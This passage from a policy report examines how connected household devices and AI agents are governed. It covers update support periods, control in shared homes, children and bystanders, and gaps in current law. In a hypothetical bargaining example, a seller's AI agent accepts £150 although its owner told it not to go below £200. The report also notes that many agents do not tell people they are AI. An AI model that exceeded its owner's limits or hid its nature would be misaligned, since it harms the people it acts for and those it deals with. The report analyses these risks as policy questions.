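Security certification for devices is fragmented between countries. Matthias Hudobnik, a lawyer and engineer, told the EuroDIG session that no global framework exists for countries to recognise one another's certification. A lock maker may therefore have to prove much the same thing several times. Panesar and colleagues point out that schemes in Britain, Australia, the EU and the US all call for makers to provide a way to report flaws, which would be an easy place to start mutual recognition. The economist Jonathan Cave suggested at the June IGF session that countries recognise each other's standards and let makers show "equivalent performance" by other means.

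No institution is yet responsible for making agents' identity systems work together. Until a standards body takes this on, large buyers could require their suppliers' systems to be compatible. A common stop signal would do more for human control than a common message format, which would do little by itself. But a stop signal needs agreement on who may send it, because anyone able to forge it could halt a competitor's agents.

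### Products that outlive their support

A front-door lock may work for 15 years, but its maker may stop fixing its software after five. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) checked makers' web pages for 184 connected products and found that nearly 89 per cent didn't give the length of software support (*Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Software Updates May Leave You Smarting*, 2024). The FTC warns that products without updates may lose their "smart" functions, become insecure or stop working.

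In a linked home these products accumulate. If a household keeps 20 devices for ten years each, and the makers support them for five, about ten are unsupported at any time. Each may give an attacker a way to reach the other devices. *Pre 12* (2025), Digital Watch's report on the EuroDIG session, includes a case in which attackers entered a company's systems through its poorly secured air conditioning. Cave pointed out that buyers think about security when they choose a product but much less afterwards. Professionals neglect updates too. Hudobnik said that smart energy meters seldom receive them once installed.

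Sometimes a device's maker disappears. Qardio, which made connected health monitors, appears to have stopped shipping products in the second half of 2024. Panesar and colleagues found customers' posts saying that its website kept taking orders and payments until August 2025. Researchers had discovered flaws in Qardio's heart-health apps and blood pressure monitor, and it is unclear who could fix them now.

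Lawmakers have started by requiring disclosure. Since April 2024, British law has required makers of smart devices to state a minimum period of security updates, with a clear end date. The consumer group Which? checked 128 brands within days of the law taking effect and judged that 59 per cent complied, according to The Press and Journal. Which?'s *How long will your smart tech last?* reports that some of the published policies promised only a year of updates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will go further by generally requiring at least five years of support for products sold from December 2027.

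Neither rule helps much once a maker has gone out of business. If a product can work without the maker's servers, the resident at least still has a usable lock or boiler. A maker could also deposit its software with a third party that would release it if the company failed, though someone would still have to find and fix the flaws.

### Who controls a shared home?

A firm can put a named manager in control, but in a home several people may have a claim to control, and usually only one of them holds the account.

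Suppose the resident in the earlier examples lives with her elderly father. She has told the assistant to keep the heating at 18°C, but her father is cold and wants 22°C. If the assistant always obeys the account holder, her father has less control over his own room than he would with an ordinary thermostat. If it obeys the latest command, the temperature goes up and down all day. Choosing the safest option doesn't help when both temperatures are safe.

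Dividing the powers may be better than looking for one person to hold them all. Everyone who lives in the house could see what the devices record about them, open the doors from inside and adjust the heating in their own room within safe limits. The account holder could still decide which devices to add and what the assistant may buy. If she changed a rule that affected her father, the system would notify him.

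This would settle many ordinary disagreements, but it could fail where one resident controls or threatens another. An abusive partner who holds the account could switch these protections off or, if that were impossible, might still punish anyone who used them. Device makers can make covert surveillance harder and give someone who moves out a quick way to cut off a former partner's access, but a court, not the device maker, may have to decide who has a right to live in the house.

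Guidance for organisations offers little help here because it assumes someone has already settled who is in charge. The makers of household hubs are best placed to act, since the hub determines whose commands the other devices follow.

### Children, older people and bystanders

Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights at the London School of Economics, criticised the word "user" at an IGF session in December 2024 because she thinks it leads people to overlook children's particular needs and rights (Digital Watch, *DC-IoT & DC-CRIDE*, 2024). Another speaker, Pratishtha Arora, pointed out that devices also affect children who never use them, such as a baby in a room with a voice assistant.

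A device can hardly adapt to children unless it can detect which people are children. But Livingstone warned that current methods of checking age may themselves fail to respect children's rights. Cave added that privacy rules may prevent a company from collecting the data it would need to judge a child's maturity. He also doubted that fixed age limits make sense, because children's abilities develop gradually and some children understand new technology better than the people who write the rules. If every decision is left to parents, they may shut children out of things they have a right to see. In the shared home, a 15-year-old could reasonably know when the assistant is tracking him, even if his mother decides whether it may.

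For older people, the main question is often what happens when a device fails. The programme of the 2025 Internet Governance Forum (IGF) listed a workshop on how to protect children and older people when connected systems break down, including with care devices that keep working offline. Jutta Croll, who chairs a German foundation for digital inclusion, told the June IGF session that some people need help to understand security labels. That help matters, but a nephew who sets up his aunt's alarm may keep the password, which gives him control over her home that she may not know about.

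Bystanders have even less control. Livingstone noted that people may not know that the devices around them are operating or collecting data. A courier filmed by a doorbell camera has no account with its maker and no way to switch it off. Software agents create a similar problem, because someone who doesn't know that an agent wrote to her can't ask for a person instead. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI for 21 of the 30 agents.

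### When two consumers' agents bargain

Reid and colleagues leave dealings between two private individuals' agents to future work, because their framework assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents. For example, if two people let their agents negotiate the sale of a used bicycle, the seller's agent might accept £150 although she told it not to go below £200. Neither person has a risk department, a procurement contract or a log that the other would trust. Consumer law is also of limited use, since it mostly protects people who buy from businesses.

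The agents may be unequal too. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which more capable agents got significantly better results when negotiating with other agents. If the better agent costs more, people who can't afford it may lose a little on every sale without noticing. A marketplace could let both people confirm the final terms, or offer both sides the same agent, though they would then have to trust the marketplace.

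### Buyers who cannot inspect what they buy

A small firm that rents an agent from a large supplier has some of the same problems. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets businesses build agents from templates. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't foresee every use of these agents and that its customers can't inspect the underlying model. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. Such platforms often leave the choice of safeguards to the customer, who may have nobody qualified to make it. Changing supplier may not help much, because nearly all the agents in the index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

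Countries that import their technology face this on a larger scale. At the EuroDIG session, Alexander Savchuk of Ukraine's Institute of International Relations said that Russia had exploited flaws in Chinese-made security cameras in public places in Ukraine. Chris Buckridge, who works on international cyber security, warned that poorer regions will be more exposed to AI-assisted attacks if they lack AI-assisted defences. Cave observed that countries that mainly use a technology weigh its risks differently from countries that make it, although the countries that make it often have more influence over the rules.

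Large buyers can sometimes change this through what they refuse to buy. Panesar and colleagues found that 44 of 48 makers of business equipment gave people a way to report flaws, compared with about 41 per cent of consumer brands. Demands from corporate customers may explain part of the difference, though the business sample is small. Croll cites Section 508 as a precedent, a US law that requires federal agencies to buy technology that disabled people can use.

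Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa said that few governments use the available security standards when purchasing, perhaps because they lack the staff or money. Small countries could share the cost by testing products together and buying under one contract. Small firms could do something similar through a trade association. Either group would need to buy enough that the supplier would care about losing its business.

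### Do existing rules already cover this?

A sceptic might say that connected systems need better enforcement of existing rules, not another set of practices, because security, product safety and consumer laws already apply to many of them. Britain's law on connected products, which DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* calls the world's first of its kind, offers some support for this view. Panesar and colleagues looked at the most popular connected brands in several shops. At the British chain Currys, 10 of 15 brands had a way to report flaws in 2024, and 15 of 15 did in 2025. Some makers name the law in their new policies.

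The law is probably not the only cause, since the share also rose in the US and continental Europe, to between 77 and 78 per cent in both. Part of the American increase may come from a change in method, because the researchers checked 29 brands at Walmart in 2024 but only the top 15 in 2025, and popular brands tend to do better. Global brands may also have adopted one policy for every country, in which case the British law helped buyers elsewhere.

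The law works less well for obscure products. On Amazon's British site, only 9 of the 15 popular brands had a reporting policy. Which?'s *Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech* examined 282 listings and judged that 88 per cent broke the rule on stating update periods. Most of these products had no brand, and so no website on which to state the period, and a fine of up to £10 million is little deterrent when nobody can find the maker.

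The British government is rewriting its wider product safety rules, and the regulator, OPSS, reports that consultations on the next reforms began at the end of March 2026. Which? (2026) supports merging the powers in what it calls a fragmented enforcement system into a single set. This could make marketplaces more careful about what they sell, but it would solve only some of the problems described above.

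| Gap | Where existing rules help | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that controls work | The EU will require makers of high-risk AI to design for human oversight | Whether that oversight prevents harm in use |
| Near misses | Makers must report flaws that attackers exploit | Mistakes that a firm contains itself |
| General-purpose agents | Makers can be liable for defective software | What an assessor should approve beforehand |
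| Competing standards | Several countries ask for similar security measures | Agent identity and a common stop signal |
| Unsupported products | Makers must state, or in the EU provide, a period of updates | Makers that have closed or that nobody can trace |
| People without the account | Injured people can claim under the EU directive even if they didn't buy the product | Disagreements between residents |

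Existing rules deal best with a single product from a known maker, and less well with harm that comes from a combination of products or falls on someone who bought none of them. Reid and colleagues add that many legal regimes rest on general principles, and that nobody has yet worked out how these apply to what AI agents do. Courts may extend the principles sensibly over time, but only in cases that someone can afford to bring. Some people who are harmed, such as an elderly man who is cold in his daughter's house, are unlikely to sue.
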